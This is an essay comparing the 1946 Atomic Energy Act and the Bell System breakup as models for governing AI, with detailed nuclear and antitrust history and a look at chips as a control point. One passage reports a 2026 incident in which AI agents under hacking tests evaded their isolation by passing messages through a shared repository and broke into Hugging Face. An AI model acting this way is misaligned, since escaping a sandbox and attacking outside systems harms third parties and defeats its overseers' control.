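# The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the breakup of the Bell System as precedents for governing AI

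## Why two American precedents are set against each other

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy in the United States a monopoly of the federal government. The government took the opposite approach to telephones, leaving most of them to a private monopoly, the Bell System, which it regulated and finally broke up in 1984. Both technologies were powerful and required a lot of capital. People now cite both cases as models for governing artificial intelligence (AI), though rarely in the same argument.

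The federal government started the wartime atomic bomb project and oversaw all of it, which Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats as the crucial difference from AI. The 1946 Act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the owner of all "fissionable material", meaning uranium-235, plutonium-239 and similar substances that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The Act also barred the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses, as Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND policy institute. Also in 1946, American officials drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international body run all dangerous atomic work. The version that went to the United Nations, the Baruch Plan, failed. Scholars' explanations include Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty and too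 much secrecy, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies into the business, a change that The National Interest (2025) recommends as a model for AI. In 1974 two agencies took over the Commission's work, one for safety regulation and one for research, as The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) recounts.

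Private companies built the American telephone system. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which headed the Bell System, bought up local rivals until the Justice Department objected. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, it promised to connect independent companies to its network and to limit its acquisitions. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes how quickly exceptions weakened that promise. Congress dropped the restriction in 1921, and by 1934 the federal regulator had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions, by the count in History of Computer Communications. That left one regulated company with most local telephone service, the long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research arm Bell Labs. The Justice Department sued in 1949 and got a settlement in 1956 that restricted AT&T's business without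 splitting it. It sued again in 1974, and this time AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which were regrouped into seven in 1984. American Heritage describes AT&T as bigger than General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined.

| Year | Atomic energy | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | | AT&T gives the Kingsbury Commitment |
| 1918–19 | | Washington takes over the telephones in wartime, then returns them |
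| 1921 | | The Willis–Graham Act lets telephone companies merge with official approval |
| 1934 | | The Communications Act creates the Federal Communications Commission |
| 1946 | Atomic Energy Act; Acheson–Lilienthal report; Baruch Plan | |
| 1949 | First Soviet bomb test | The Justice Department sues AT&T |
| 1954 | A revised Act admits private companies | |
| 1956 | | A consent decree confines AT&T's business and opens its patents |
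| 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency begins | |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | |
| 1974 | Congress splits up the Atomic Energy Commission | The Justice Department sues AT&T again |
| 1982 | | AT&T agrees to give up its local companies |
| 1984 | | The breakup takes effect |
| 1996 | | The Telecommunications Act lets telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets |

Congress in 1946 feared that whoever held enough plutonium could destroy a city, so the Atomic Energy Act began with who might hold it. In the Bell System case, the Justice Department objected to the power that owning both the wires and the equipment factory gave AT&T over customers and competitors. Neither remedy suits the other problem well. Splitting plutonium production among competing companies would have alarmed the Congress of 1946. The federal government ran the telephones only once, during the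 First World War, and gave them back in 1919. Bethel University's *Telephony in the 1900s* describes the return as peaceful. AI is hard to match to either precedent because it may combine the physical danger with the private power.

### What is scarce, and what the law can do

Fissile material is hard to make for reasons of physics. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and only about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two because they are the same element. A plant has to exploit a difference in weight of about 1%, and each pass through the machinery separates them so slightly that the plant must repeat the process many times. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor has to make it from uranium, and a heavily shielded chemical plant then has to extract it from the lethally radioactive fuel. Such plants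 are large and few, so inspectors can find them.

An AI model consists of numbers called weights. To train a model, thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time. Developers pay most of the cost of training before the first customer pays anything. Running the finished model takes chips and electricity for every answer, so that cost rises with use. People in the field call the chips and computing time together "compute". Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes the industry as a stack, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then models, then the applications people use. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate, without naming its source, that the leading developers spend less than 40% of their compute on running models for users. If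 that is roughly right, most of their compute goes to making the next model. The finished weights are a file, so anyone who obtains them can copy them for almost nothing, which is not true of plutonium.

The government used antitrust law against the Bell System. The oldest federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement and forbids a company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out. A company does not violate the Act just by being large. The Justice Department enforces the Act by suing in federal court, and a judge can order a guilty company to change its conduct or sell parts of itself. The two sides can also settle. A settlement that a court approves and enforces is called a consent decree, and it binds the company even though no trial has decided who was right. The terms may differ greatly from what the government wanted. In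 its 1949 suit, the government sought to make AT&T sell Western Electric, but the 1956 decree included no sale of assets, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

### Why both come up in 2026

A few private companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. President Trump summoned the industry in September 2026, and RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) names guests from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Musk's X, Nvidia, Meta, Google and Microsoft. These companies include most of the American developers of such models and the main suppliers of their chips and data centres.

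PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) puts this year's capital expenditure at $700–870 billion, without citing a source. The low end is credible, since the total in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) comes from those four companies' plans alone.

The companies' own products have also escaped their control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents are AI models that act through software tools without a person directing each step. The test environments were supposed to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents passed messages through a software repository that the environments shared, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. METR, an independent testing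 group, estimated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

The atomic comparison was common well before July. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples from inside the government. In 2024, a congressional commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), which rejects the whole comparison, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example to follow.

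The Bell comparison, by contrast, appeals mostly to people who study monopolies. *Is Antitrust Enough?* (Eby, 2026), a sceptical review of the legal scholar Tim Wu's latest book, explains that Wu credits the opening of AT&T's network with the birth of the online services industry. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring model companies from related AI markets and chip designers from investing in AI developers. This is structural separation, which forbids one company from owning two stages of an industry. Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He writes that regulators in 1956 saw telephones and punch-card machines and missed the convergence of computing and communications, which was about to matter more. He concedes that nobody can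 know whether that year's decrees slowed AI.

The two camps draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. People who have plutonium in mind welcome the small number of frontier AI developers because inspectors have few companies to check, while people who have AT&T in mind see that concentration as the problem.

The sharpest clash so far is over whether competing AI laboratories may agree to slow development. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss joint limits on its pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He needs one because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is close to what the Sherman Act exists to stop. Lawfare argues for relief because the mere possibility of enforcement can deter careful companies from cooperating on safety. The Trump administration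 called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative expects a cartel, with safety rules that only rich incumbents could afford to meet.

These critics suspect that talk of "risk" hides a question about power. They may be right about who would profit, but that does not settle whether the hazard is real. Agents did break into Hugging Face, regardless of what Anthropic stands to gain from a slowdown. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Narechania and Sitaraman, makes a more careful argument that some of the most prominent worries about AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, might come partly from the structure of the market. That is plausible for bias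 and privacy, but much less so for help with a biological weapon, which is as dangerous from one of ten sellers as from a monopolist.

The precedents do not divide opinion quite this neatly. Gibbons thinks the atomic analogy mostly misleads but finds it useful on the question of power, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model under little more restraint. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) makes both arguments, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction and objecting to the oligarchs who hold it. The government has combined them too. The four leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force include the Director of National Intelligence, who is a security official, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who enforces antitrust law.

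### Five questions for testing an analogy

Works that compare the 1946 Act directly with the Bell cases are hard to find. Hatz reviewed 43 studies, all chosen because they draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Brookings' essay on the 1996 Act is limited to telecommunications. Comparing the two precedents therefore means combining separate literatures. Hatz gives a reason to think this worthwhile even where the precedents don't closely resemble AI. People can learn from why an old policy would fail for AI, and a radical policy that officials once took seriously widens the range of options people will consider now.

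Vermeer's RAND study comes closest to supplying a method. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and scores them on whether they posed security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, were hard to develop, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Encryption was risky too, but it was cheap to develop and involved no physical assets to control. American export controls on it failed to stop determined users and lost American software companies sales. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style governance might suit AI if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that an authority can monitor. He doubts that any country could keep sole ownership of frontier AI, since Americans went on believing they had an atomic monopoly after it had ended. But his study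 leaves out the telephone, and none of his criteria covers who holds power over a technology once it works, a question the Bell cases raise.

Five questions, then, decide how far either precedent carries over to AI.

1. What was the harm? In 1946 it was a nuclear explosion, and a single failure would have been too many. In the Bell cases it was exclusion and overcharging, which a court could correct years late and still do some good. Claims about AI cover the whole range. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. The events of July 2026 have made the danger of hacking concrete, though they fell well short of catastrophe.

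2. What could an authority count and withhold? An input that a technology cannot do without, and that an authority can find, count and withhold, is a control point. Fissile material was one. So was the wire into the house, and Eby argues that here the Bell analogy weakens, because AT&T's lines were the only route to the customer whereas software copies without limit. For AI the usual candidate is the advanced chip, which several of the proposals in Hatz's review treat as the counterpart of fissile material.

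3. How did costs behave with scale? A market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more is a natural monopoly, and splitting the firm makes the service dearer. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) gives the intuition for telephones: a duplicate set of wires and switches made little sense. Training an AI model has something of this character, since the developer pays once however many people use the result. Running it has less, because every answer costs money.

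4. Who had built the technology? The state had paid for the bomb, so Congress in 1946 was largely moving public property from the Army to a civilian agency. Private investors had paid for the telephone network, and private investors are paying for AI. A government that wanted to own frontier AI would have to buy it, seize it or build its own, and the small public stakes under discussion in 2026 would give it a share of the profits without control.

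5. Who checked the controller? AT&T had regulators above it, and the Justice Department could take it to court, though that took until 1984 to change the company's shape. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, oversaw weapons research and wrote the safety rules for the industry it was promoting, and this lasted until Congress split it up. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, sees the same conflict coming for AI even with partial ownership, because a state that holds shares in a company may be slower to investigate it.

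## How the 1946 Act made atomic energy a state monopoly, and how the monopoly ended

Congress debated atomic energy for ten months before it passed the 1946 Act. The Army already had the plants and the bombs, and politicians, generals and scientists disagreed about who inside the government should run them next. Almost none of the debate was about private ownership.

### Military or civilian control

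The War Department moved first. Its lawyers drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945, with President Truman's support. Under the bill, a full-time Administrator and a deputy would have run the new atomic commission. The sponsors described both posts as civilian, but several provisions seemed to give the military indirect ways to keep its influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

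Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led much of the wartime research, found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, did not. They had put up with military control during the war and wanted to talk freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Time's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reports that some scientists thought nationalising atomic research would be a fatal error and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The scientists' lobbying slowed the bill, Senator Arthur Vandenberg stalled it, and Truman withdrew his support.

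Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on December 20. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed it. He thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he objected to leaving atomic weapons in civilian custody. He also expected part-time posts to attract more eminent commissioners than the full-time ones McMahon proposed, as Atomic Archive recounts. The Senate passed the bill on June 1, 1946. The House wanted one military officer on the commission but dropped the demand in the final negotiations, Time reported.

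The May–Johnson bill, like McMahon's, rested on the view that government control of atomic energy was necessary, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The scientists who defeated the May–Johnson bill got a harsher secrecy law than the one they had fought. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while McMahon's bill was still in committee. Senators rewrote its section on the "dissemination" of information as one on "control". The maximum penalty became death, compared with ten years in prison under the May–Johnson bill.

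### What Congress took and what it left in private hands

Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* by declaring that the social and economic effects of civilian use of atomic energy could not yet be determined and that it would have to revise the law from time to time. It then wrote a different rule for each stage of production.

The strictest rule gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material, including any produced later. If a university made a little plutonium with its own money, the Commission would still own it but would pay the university compensation. The Commission could lend material for research, medical treatment or licensed uses, but never enough for one borrower to make a bomb, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety rules. It could also add new substances to the definition of fissile material without going back to Congress.

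The Commission also owned the plants, with one exception. A private laboratory could keep equipment that produced fissile material for research if the equipment could not make enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The Commission decided which equipment met that test. Anyone manufacturing production equipment, or important parts designed for it, needed a licence.

Private companies could, however, prospect for uranium ore, mine it and sell it. They needed a licence only once the ore had left the ground, and even then not for small quantities. The Commission could guarantee prices to encourage mining and requisition supplies if necessary. By June 1957, 12 uranium mills were operating, only one of them owned by the government, according to a semiannual report to Congress by the Atomic Energy Commission (1957). The Commission had also paid more than $10.5 million in bonuses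 to 1,066 operators of new mines. Ore cannot be used in a bomb until it has gone through an enrichment plant or a reactor, and the government owned those.

Civilian devices that used atomic energy required licences, which Congress made hard to get. Before the Commission could license any new kind of use, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. The Act also barred licences for devices that produced fissile material as they ran. This ruled out almost all private nuclear power stations, because nearly every practical power reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which is fissile. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the result as a government monopoly over the core of the technology, in civilian as well as military use.

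Congress created a public monopoly but also worried about private ones. It required licences to be nonexclusive. If a licensee's business might restrain trade or keep new competitors out, the Commission had to refuse the licence or attach conditions to it, and it had to consult the Attorney General on those conditions.

The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and it revoked existing patents of that kind in return for compensation. An inventor had 60 days to report such an invention to the Commission. The Commission could declare a patent on a civilian invention "affected with the public interest". Any licensee could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order the licensee to stop.

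The Commission itself set the amount of compensation. An owner who thought it too low received half at once and could sue for the rest.

### Information that is secret from birth

The 1946 Act made "restricted data" secret from the moment it was created, whereas a document ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it. Restricted data meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. It stayed secret until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The definition did not require the data to come from the government, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created restricted data. Lawyers later called this doctrine "born secret".

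Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty, but only if a jury recommended it. Nobody could get access to the data until the FBI had investigated their character, associations and loyalty, and contractors had to agree to this rule in writing.

The doctrine got its main test in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had never held a security clearance, had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the restricted data provisions, which Congress had carried over into later law, and in March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Chuck Hansen, with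 much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

No appeals court therefore ever decided whether the government can lawfully forbid people to publish an idea they worked out for themselves. The provisions are still in force, but they worked poorly in practice, since a second outsider had reached similar conclusions within months. They work best when the necessary knowledge is kept inside government plants, as most of it was in 1946.

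### Who checked the Commission

Five commissioners ran the agency. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could hold no other job, and after the first appointments they served staggered five-year terms. Three outside committees watched over them. The two government committees that dealt with weapons policy, one military and one congressional, mostly favored building more weapons.

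The General Advisory Committee had nine civilian members, most of them scientists in the early years, and Oppenheimer was its first chairman. It had to meet at least four times a year and could only advise. In October 1949 it advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

The Military Liaison Committee had more leverage. The Commission had to consult it on everything the committee considered military, from bomb design to storage. The committee could appeal decisions to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the dispute to the President. Civilian custody of the weapons, which Groves had opposed, lasted until 1951. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Commission's first years, records a break in civilian custody that spring, during the Korean War, and further conflicts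 with the military over the issue. The armed forces held most of the stockpile by the end of the decade.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members of the same party from either house. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Few committees have had as much power over an agency or known as much about one. Its members used that power chiefly to push the Commission to produce more. McMahon, who had fought for civilian control, became its chairman and one of the strongest advocates of the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Duncan describe how, by the summer of 1951, the Commission faced demands for higher production from both Congress and the military.

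Some who had campaigned for a civilian agency were soon disappointed in it. Louis Ridenour, a physicist and dean at the University of Illinois who had supported McMahon's bill, complained in 1948 to David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, that the Commission was reluctant to do anything that might displease ultraconservatives in Congress or the armed forces. Hewlett and Duncan include this complaint even though they were writing for the Commission. The President and the Bomb, a website on the history of nuclear command, reports that Commission officials could change the text, so their account still needs some caution.

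Courts could review the Commission's decisions too. But someone had to know about a decision before challenging it, and secrecy limited who knew.

### How a private company ran a public plant

The Commission owned its plants and laboratories but usually had companies or universities manage them. The Army had relied on this arrangement, called contractor operation, during the war. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and the Bell System managed Sandia, another weapons laboratory. A contractor also ran the enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which started up in 1952.

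The President had to decide at least once a year how much fissile material the Commission should produce. To meet the rising targets of 1950, the Commission chose a former munitions works as the site for a plant and paid a construction company to build it. The government owned the land, the buildings and the machinery.

The Commission then hired the chemical company Union Carbide to operate it. Union Carbide was already running the Oak Ridge plants, and it ran government atomic sites for about 40 years, until 1984, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *A look back at Union Carbide’s [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy* (2012). The company hired the workforce and managed production, which consisted of pumping uranium in gas form through thousands of porous barriers to concentrate the uranium-235. The Commission owned the uranium throughout the process.

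The pumps needed enormous amounts of electricity, so the Commission contracted with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, for a power plant on one side of the Ohio River, and with a group of five private utilities for a similar plant on the other. The TVA's chairman, who was hardly a neutral judge, later cited this "race" as evidence that private enterprise is not always more efficient than government, Time reported.

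Union Carbide did not sell the enriched uranium, so it made no profit on it. Under the usual contract, the Commission reimbursed the operator's approved costs and added a fee agreed in advance. Because the fee did not rise when costs overran, operators could not increase it by overspending, but they also had little reason to economise. Some companies accepted almost no fee. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus one dollar.

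Congress let the Commission skip competitive bidding for these contracts if the Commission certified that national security required it. In exchange, the operator had to accept frequent inspections, report on its work, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting.

The companies took little financial risk and gained experience that nobody outside the programme could get. The Commission paid Union Carbide to run the plants and also bought uranium from the company's mills in Colorado. Although the monopoly was formally entirely public, most of the workers at Paducah and Oak Ridge were employed by a private company.

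### What the monopoly produced

The Commission rapidly expanded the US nuclear arsenal. According to declassified government figures, the country had 13 warheads in 1947, 299 in 1950 and 5,543 in 1957. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967.

Enrichment on this scale used a noticeable share of the country's electricity. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed finds from the records that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its busiest month, or roughly 0.9% of national generation. Many accounts put the wartime share at one-seventh, and Reed suspects that an Army engineer confused the nation's electricity with that of the TVA. Paducah's demand alone later peaked at 3,040 megawatts, about eleven times Oak Ridge's average in August 1945. By 1957 the Commission was using 6.7% of the country's electricity, according to a passage from Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* that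 a reader copied into the online notes *books/Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*.

Rhodes adds that building the new plants took more than 11% of a year's American nickel production and about a third of that year's stainless steel. He puts the Commission's capital investment at $1.4 billion in 1947 and almost $9 billion in 1955. On the Commission's tenth anniversary, Time reported a rise from $1.2 billion to almost $7 billion. The two accounts may treat unfinished plants differently, but the increase is roughly sixfold in both. Running the plants and laboratories cost another $2 billion a year.

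Civilian nuclear plants generated only 0.1% of American electricity in 1960 and 0.3% in 1965, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. In 1957, the Commission used a share of the country's electricity dozens of times larger than the 1960 figure to enrich uranium.

Civilians benefited sooner from radioactive isotopes, which reactors produce for medicine, research and industry. In its own survey, the Commission counted 4,109 American users in 1957 and estimated that isotopes saved industry about $400 million a year, though it had a strong incentive to show results.

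### What it cost

The Atomic Energy Commission built the bombs, tested them, measured the fallout and told the public how dangerous it was. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb it tested at Bikini, in the Pacific, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout landed on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, and the Navy evacuated the islanders two days later. The Commission returned them in 1957 and described the episode to Congress as an "accidental exposure". The islanders left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the land was safe.

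About 100 atmospheric tests in Nevada also spread fallout over the United States between 1951 and 1962. In 1990 Congress apologised to people who had lived downwind and began to pay compensation. The apology and payments also covered uranium miners, many of whom had developed lung cancer from breathing radioactive gas in badly ventilated mines. The Commission was the only lawful buyer for most of their ore, but it maintained that it had no authority over safety in private mines because its licensing power started only when the ore left the ground. Congress had set that limit to encourage prospecting.

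Between 1945 and 1947, government-sponsored doctors also injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it, in most cases without telling them what it was. The Army's project began the injections, and the last one took place under the Commission. In 1947 a Commission official advised keeping secret any document on human experiments that might alarm the public or lead to lawsuits, though national defence did not require this. The full story came out only in the 1990s, when a presidential committee examined several thousand federal radiation experiments.

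Oppenheimer's case showed how much power the Commission had over a critic. In December 1953 the Commission suspended his security clearance. The charges included his prewar associations with Communists, which the government had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which he had expressed while advising the Commission. A board held hearings the following spring and found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld the result four to one. The Commission had brought the charges, chosen the board and decided the appeal. Since nobody in the country could work on atomic weapons outside the Commission's program, losing his clearance ended his influence on policy. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

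The Act also damaged relations with allies. British and Canadian scientists had worked on the wartime bomb under a secret agreement that most members of Congress, including McMahon, knew nothing about. The Act banned the exchange of industrial information until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed, and its penalties for passing on weapons data covered friendly countries too. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States did not restore full cooperation on weapons with Britain until 1958. It is hard to see what the cut-off achieved, since most of the information the Soviet Union stole came from spies inside the wartime project, before the Act existed, and Britain built a bomb anyway.

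### How private companies came in

Congress ended the monopoly in stages, beginning with reactors. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors with a licence, but the government still owned all the fuel, so utilities leased their enriched uranium from it.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Private, with licences for transfer | Private, with licences for transfer | Private, with licences for transfer |
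| Power reactors | Government only | Private, with a licence | Private, with a licence |
| Reactor fuel | Government; lent for research | Government; leased to licensees | Private ownership allowed, with a licence |
| Large enrichment plants | Government | Government in practice | Government in practice; it sold the business in 1998 |
| Weapons | Government | Government | Government |

The Commission reported that by mid-1957 private organisations were building or planning ten power reactors. Private investors were paying the whole cost of three of them, including a 180,000-kilowatt plant near Chicago and a 275,000-kilowatt plant at Indian Point, north of New York City, that combined nuclear and conventional power.

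These companies still depended heavily on the government. President Eisenhower had set aside 100,000 kilograms of uranium-235, worth $1.7 billion, for peaceful uses, half of it for American users. The Commission offered to process used fuel until private plants could do it, and guaranteed to buy the plutonium that reactors produced. For selected projects, it also paid for research in exchange for technical and economic data. Secrecy still hindered the companies, and 1,327 permits for access to restricted data were in force. In the first half of 1957, the Commission sped up a review of about 18,700 classified technical documents and made about half of them public.

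Companies would not build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them, and no utility could get enough insurance. Three groups of insurers offered up to $60 million of liability cover for each installation, far more than they had offered any other industry. But a study for the Commission that March estimated that a severe reactor accident close to a city, though extremely unlikely, could in the worst case kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

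Congress responded that September with the Price–Anderson Act. The act added $500 million of government coverage to the private insurance and capped total claims at the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the damage in the study's worst case. Victims would bear any loss above the cap unless Congress later chose to help them. The arrangement subsidized the industry even in years when the Treasury paid nothing.

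### Did the monopoly delay nuclear power?

The monopoly is easy to criticize. For eight years, private companies could not own power reactors, and their engineers needed a clearance to read most of the relevant research. The Commission gave priority to bombs, then to submarines. An experimental American reactor produced a little electricity in December 1951, but the first civilian pilot plant did not open until February 1957. The Soviet Union had a small nuclear power station on the grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger one in 1956.

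But both of those stations were state-owned, and the British one was built largely to make plutonium for weapons. They support the explanation that the Commission had other priorities more than the explanation that public ownership was the obstacle.

The American companies that looked at reactors were not eager to build them either. In 1951 the Commission let four industrial teams study its secret reactor data. They reported that reactors might be profitable if the government bought the plutonium, implying that electricity sales alone would not cover the cost. After 1954 Washington debated how far the government should go to encourage commercial power, according to the Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*. Although Congress had removed the legal barrier, leased out the fuel and capped the liability, nuclear power still supplied only 0.3% of the country's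 electricity in 1965.

Reactors take years to build, so a lag proves little by itself. But reactor orders rose sharply only after December 1963, when General Electric sold a New Jersey utility a complete plant at a fixed price low enough to compete with coal. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost large sums on such contracts. Nuclear power then grew quickly and supplied about 20% of American electricity by the end of the century.

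The monopoly probably deprived the industry of a few years of experience, though nobody can know what private engineers would have invented between 1946 and 1954 if Congress had let them try. Cheap coal and oil seem to have held the industry back more than the monopoly did. The Commission also gave the industry much of what it eventually sold. The water-cooled reactors that most American utilities bought descended from the ones the Navy and the Commission had developed for submarines.

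### Fuel, enrichment and the conflict over safety

In August 1964, eighteen years after barring all private ownership of fissile material, Congress concluded that the government could control reactor fuel without owning it. It repealed the rule that the government must own all such fuel but kept the Commission's authority to regulate it, in a clause that the legal reference site CustomsMobile reprints. A utility could now own its uranium but still needed a licence to possess it, and the Commission could still control exports.

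Enrichment, the step that Congress had most wanted to control in 1946, was the last part of the civilian fuel business to leave government hands. Utilities brought their own uranium to the Commission's plants and paid to have it enriched. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the plants should operate more like a business. The GAO, Congress's auditor, then examined a plan to raise the price from $26 to $28.70 per unit of enrichment work, roughly what a commercial plant would charge. According to the Department of Energy, a government corporation took over the business in July 1993, and the government sold the corporation to private shareholders in July 1998.

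Private reactors also worsened the Commission's conflict between promotion and safety, which had mattered less while there was no private industry to promote. In its 1957 report to Congress, the Commission listed both guaranteed plutonium prices and its new health and safety regulation among the steps it had taken "toward enhancing the economic position" of private atomic energy.

A reactor near Detroit showed the danger in this. The Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build a 100,000-kilowatt plant of a new type, and the Commission supported it as a demonstration project. In June 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. The Commission withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the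 Commission because the Commission could settle the safety questions before letting the plant operate. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

By the early 1970s, utilities were ordering dozens of reactors, and critics were accusing the Commission of playing down its staff's doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the Commission in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and safety of civilian plants, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, the enrichment plants and weapons. Congress dissolved the Joint Committee three years later, when the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy.

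The 1974 law separated promotion from regulation only for civilian nuclear power. The weapons plants stayed under an agency that set production targets, hired the contractors and supervised their safety, much as the old Commission had. In June 1989 FBI agents raided one of those plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell International, which ran the plant for the government, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

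## What a state would have to own to monopolise frontier AI

The powers Congress took in 1946 depended on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Inspectors could weigh these materials, guards could lock them up, and nobody could build a bomb without one or the other. A government that wanted the same control over frontier AI would have to control several inputs, none of which has all three properties.

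### Chips and data centres

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient a government could withhold from others the way it can withhold plutonium, and that computing power comes closest. The case for compute rests on how few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, so an authority could keep a list of every one.

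Neither TSMC nor ASML is American, though. Washington can press their governments, and the Dutch have refused since 2019 to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, but the United States owns neither company. Most of the wartime uranium came from the Belgian Congo, but this did not prevent the atomic monopoly, because the United States bought the ore and did the difficult part, enrichment, at home. With chips, most of the difficult part happens in Taiwan, although TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

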